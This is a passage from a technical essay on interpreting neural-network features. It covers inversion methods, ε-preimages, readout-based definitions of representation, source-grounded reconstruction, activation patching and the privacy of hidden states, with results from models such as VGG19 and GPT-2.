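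Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe or an inversion method fails on one of these models, missing information can't be the reason. This is correct for their idealised model, but it makes "the features retain this detail" true of every detail in every prompt, so the claim can't help to compare two layers or explain what a model has learned to ignore. To be useful, the claim has to mean that changing the detail changes the features by enough to matter.

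### Reading what similar inputs have in common

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, make "enough" explicit. They ask which inputs give features within a set distance ε of the target:

{x : D(Φ(x), Φ₀) ≤ ε},

where D is a measure of distance. They call this set the ε-preimage. As with earlier sampling methods, what the members share counts as retained and what varies counts as lost, but only at the chosen tolerance.

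For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers: how often a letter occurs, and the letter's place in the alphabet multiplied by 0.01. Three occurrences of g give (3, 0.07), and three of c give (3, 0.03). The layer is injective because no two cases have the same features. If the target is (3, 0.07), changing g to c moves the features by 0.04, or about 1.3% of the target's length, whereas adding a fourth g moves them by 33%. If ε is 10%, the preimage contains three occurrences of any letter, and we would say that the layer encodes the count but not the letter. If ε is 1%, the preimage no longer contains three occurrences of c.

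To find members of the preimage, Huang and colleagues train a small language model to generate inputs from their features. They sample from it with extra randomness and add noise to the features, so that it also produces inputs other than the original. They then run each sample through the network under study and measure how far its features are from the target. This revives the idea behind Mahendran and Vedaldi's repeated searches. Nash and colleagues had also sampled from a trained model, but Huang and colleagues use the measured distance to decide which samples belong to the preimage, so a decoder's mistake can't count as an invariance.

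The decoder could still miss whole groups of valid inputs, which would make the features seem more specific than they are. Huang and colleagues checked one of their cases by listing the possible inputs. In others, they built possible counterexamples by hand, and these always fell outside the preimage.

One experiment by Huang and colleagues used a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. It answered 99.5% of new examples correctly. They then examined its features for an input in which the letter to be counted, g, occurred three times. They set ε to 10% of the length of the target features.

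Partway through the first layer, at the position of the g after the bar, every sample in the preimage was a question about g, but some contained four g's instead of three. After that layer's final step, only samples with exactly three remained, so the layer had moved inputs with different counts further apart. In the second layer, the model copies information from this position to the colon, where it will write its answer. At the colon, the samples still had a count of three, but the letter being counted could be c or m as well as g. The model had kept the count it needed and largely dropped the letter, although Huang and colleagues note that a trace of the letter remained.

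The result is easier to interpret than a single reconstruction, which would have shown one string with three copies of one letter without indicating which aspect mattered. But the researchers choose ε, and they adjust it until the preimage shows a coherent concept. A smaller value would bring back the letter. The distance measure also weights all directions in the features equally, while the next layer may amplify some and discard others, so a difference that looks negligible could still affect the answer.

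### Representation defined by recovery

Onoo and colleagues make recovery the definition of representation. On their account, features h represent a signal s if a chosen readout procedure π recovers it:

π(h) = s.

Under this definition, the readout determines what the features represent, regardless of what caused them. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. On a purely causal account, the brain activity represents a rope, because a rope produced it. With the person's report as the readout, the activity represents a snake, and so misrepresents the scene. The definition also covers dreams, which have content but no object in front of the eyes.

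Many different features can represent the same image in this sense, and Onoo and colleagues measured how many by adding random noise to the features before inverting them. They inverted the features by gradient search, with an untrained network as the prior for images. They measured distance as one minus the correlation, so identical patterns are 0 apart and unrelated ones are 1 apart. They tested 64 photographs and 64 passages of text.

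In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the features could be moved by a distance of 0.7 and the image still recovered to within 0.1 of the original pixels. Under the formula used for this distance, 0.7 corresponds to noise with about ten times the variance of the features. The representation size is the largest distance that still allows such a recovery. The table's middle column gives the number of features per input value, where a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values.

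| Where the noise was added | Features per pixel value | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 1 | 0.32 |
| First layer of block 1 | 21.3 | 0.81 |
| First layer of block 2 | 10.7 | 0.78 |
| First layer of block 3 | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| First layer of block 4 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| First layer of block 5 | 0.7 | 0.11 |

The top row is a control without VGG19, in which the prior alone has to remove the noise. Comparison with this control shows that the prior can't explain the results for the first three blocks. For the fourth block, the average is only slightly above the control and results vary a lot between images. For the fifth, the average is below the control. The robustness is therefore limited to the earlier layers, although the argument about abstraction matters most for the deep ones.

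Redundancy probably explains most of the pattern. If 20 features depend on the same pixel value and each has independent noise, averaging them reduces the variance of the noise twentyfold. Onoo and colleagues also point to redundancy and reproduce the pattern with a simple model of 100 artificial neurons that respond to one number.

Other networks gave less uniform results. DINOv2's lower and middle layers behaved like VGG19's. CLIP's lower layers did too on average, but the search was unstable and often returned an image of a single colour. For text, recovery from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m was almost perfect even at a distance of 0.7. With GPT-2, Onoo and colleagues recovered tokens more often than chance but never reached high accuracy from noisy features. This doesn't conflict with SipIt's perfect score on GPT-2, which came from clean features. The readouts also differ, and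 a search over blends of words can get stuck where checking one token at a time would succeed. Under this definition, getting stuck would count as a failure to represent the text.

The choice of readout may also explain one of Onoo and colleagues' comparisons. They found that images of random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer of VGG19, and they connect this to how well the network has learned to handle an image. But their prior resists producing noise, as Ulyanov and colleagues had shown, so the readout might have failed on these images regardless of the network.

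The main objection is that recovering detail with an outside method doesn't show that the network uses that detail. Suppose we modify a classifier so that each layer also passes along an exact copy of the image, which no other part of the network reads. We could then reconstruct the image perfectly from any layer. If we say a layer represents whatever inversion can recover, every layer now represents every pixel, yet the classifier gives the same answers as before for the same reasons.

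The definition could accommodate this objection, since it allows any readout. In the rope example, the readout is the person's own report, which is part of the person's behaviour. For a classifier, the counterpart would be its later layers. Onoo and colleagues' experiments used an optimisation that no part of VGG19 performs, so they measured what an outside observer could recover.

### Keeping the original input

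In the 2026 preprint *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Kaixiang Shu objects to searching for an image whose features match the given ones, because matching the features doesn't single out one inverse. The search also uses the network's derivatives at its current candidate, not at the image that produced the features.

Shu proposes running the original image through the network, keeping the derivatives from that run, and tracing the features back through them. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't recover a layer's input, because it passes back sensitivities instead of undoing the layer. For example, if a layer multiplies an input of 2 by 3 to give 6, backpropagation multiplies the 6 by 3 again and gives 18. If examples show that the true input is always a ninth of the backpropagated value, dividing by 9 recovers the 2. Shu fits a matrix that makes this kind of correction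 at each chosen stage of the network, typically from 4,096 images. In a network with attention, the right correction varies from image to image, so Shu fits a second matrix to reduce the remaining error.

After this preparation, the method needs no search. On an 18-layer ResNet, it took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 24 seconds for a search of 2,000 steps. Its images were also much more similar to the originals, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.04 for the search, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity comparison is unfair, however, because only one of the two methods had access to the original image.

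That requirement is the method's main drawback. Someone who has only the features can't use it, so its results aren't evidence about privacy. The requirement also makes the pictures poor evidence of what the features contain. In a test on the same ResNet, Shu combined the features of image A with the derivatives from image B. The result had a similarity of 0.94 to B and only 0.03 to A. Most of what a viewer would recognise had come from the derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network had the same problem with the positions of edges.

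Shu accepts that the picture depends on both, and says that resemblance to the original isn't what makes an inverse correct. The features do affect the picture, since setting them to zero leaves it blank and selecting different channels changes it. The method may therefore help to compare channels within one image. But it addresses how this input produced the features rather than which inputs share them, so it doesn't establish what information survived.

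### Testing use by changing the features

To find out whether a network uses some of its features, a researcher can change them and watch the output. Shu ran this test on a vision transformer that divides an image into 49 patches and computes features for each. Its classifier reads only a separate position that gathers information from the patches. Changing the patch features affected the prediction at intermediate stages but not at the last stage, after which nothing reads them. The reconstruction method can still turn these last-stage features into a picture.

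Huang and colleagues tested their account of the counting transformer with activation patching, which replaces selected features with those from another input. They changed one character before the bar, so that the count changed but the question stayed the same, and copied features from the altered input into the original. Replacing the first layer's attention output at the letter after the bar produced the whole effect on the answer, and then replacing the second layer's output at the colon added almost nothing. When they replaced the output at the colon first, that produced the whole effect, and replacing the output at the letter added nothing. The count therefore travels along the path that the preimages had suggested.

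Together, the preimages and patching provide much stronger evidence than either would alone. The preimages suggested what the features at each position encode, and patching showed that the model's answer depends on those features. Patching alone would have located the path through the network but not shown what information it carries.

Shu also picked groups of channels in GPT-2 that seemed to favour the predicted word over its closest rival, and removed them. Removing 32 such channels reduced the gap between the two words' logits by 0.57, while removing 32 random channels had almost no effect. This confirms that the chosen channels matter, but not that the structure visible in their inverse is the reason, because removing them also removes the other information they carry.

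Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, another single-author preprint, compared what distinguishes prompts with what drives predictions. At a middle layer in each of ten language models, he found the 128 directions in which small changes to the features affect the model's loss most. When he kept only these directions, the distances between prompts shrank about as much as they would with any 128 directions, which for features of 4,096 numbers is to about 18% of their original size (√(128/4,096)). The prompts remained distinct, but the larger models' predictions were ruined. Removing these directions and keeping the rest hardly changed the predictions.

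Part of the features can therefore identify the prompt and still be nearly useless for predicting the next word. Sensitivity to small changes was also a poor guide to what the models needed. But the pattern reversed in the GPT-2 models. For the largest models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, too few to identify them reliably.

The information that identifies an input can be hard to remove from its features. Bell tried adding 1,536 kinds of random noise to the features, and none even moderately protected the prompt while keeping the predictions moderately accurate. If removing a detail doesn't change a network's output, the network may still rely on that detail, because it may hold two copies and be able to use either.

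The same problem arises when a language model is trained to describe another model's features in words. Suppose the prompt is "17 × 24 =" and the description includes the answer, 408. The original model may have computed the product, or the describing model may have recovered the prompt from the features and multiplied the numbers itself. Because the features nearly always identify the prompt, a capable describing model could report anything that follows from it, including things the original model never worked out. Huang and colleagues' decoder has a related tendency, since its training rewards recovering the exact input, and they have to add randomness to get anything else. One control is to give the describing model only the prompt. If it still answers 408, the description is no evidence that the original model had found the answer. Patching in the features from "17 × 25 =" and checking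 whether the original model now answers 425 would test more directly what those features do.
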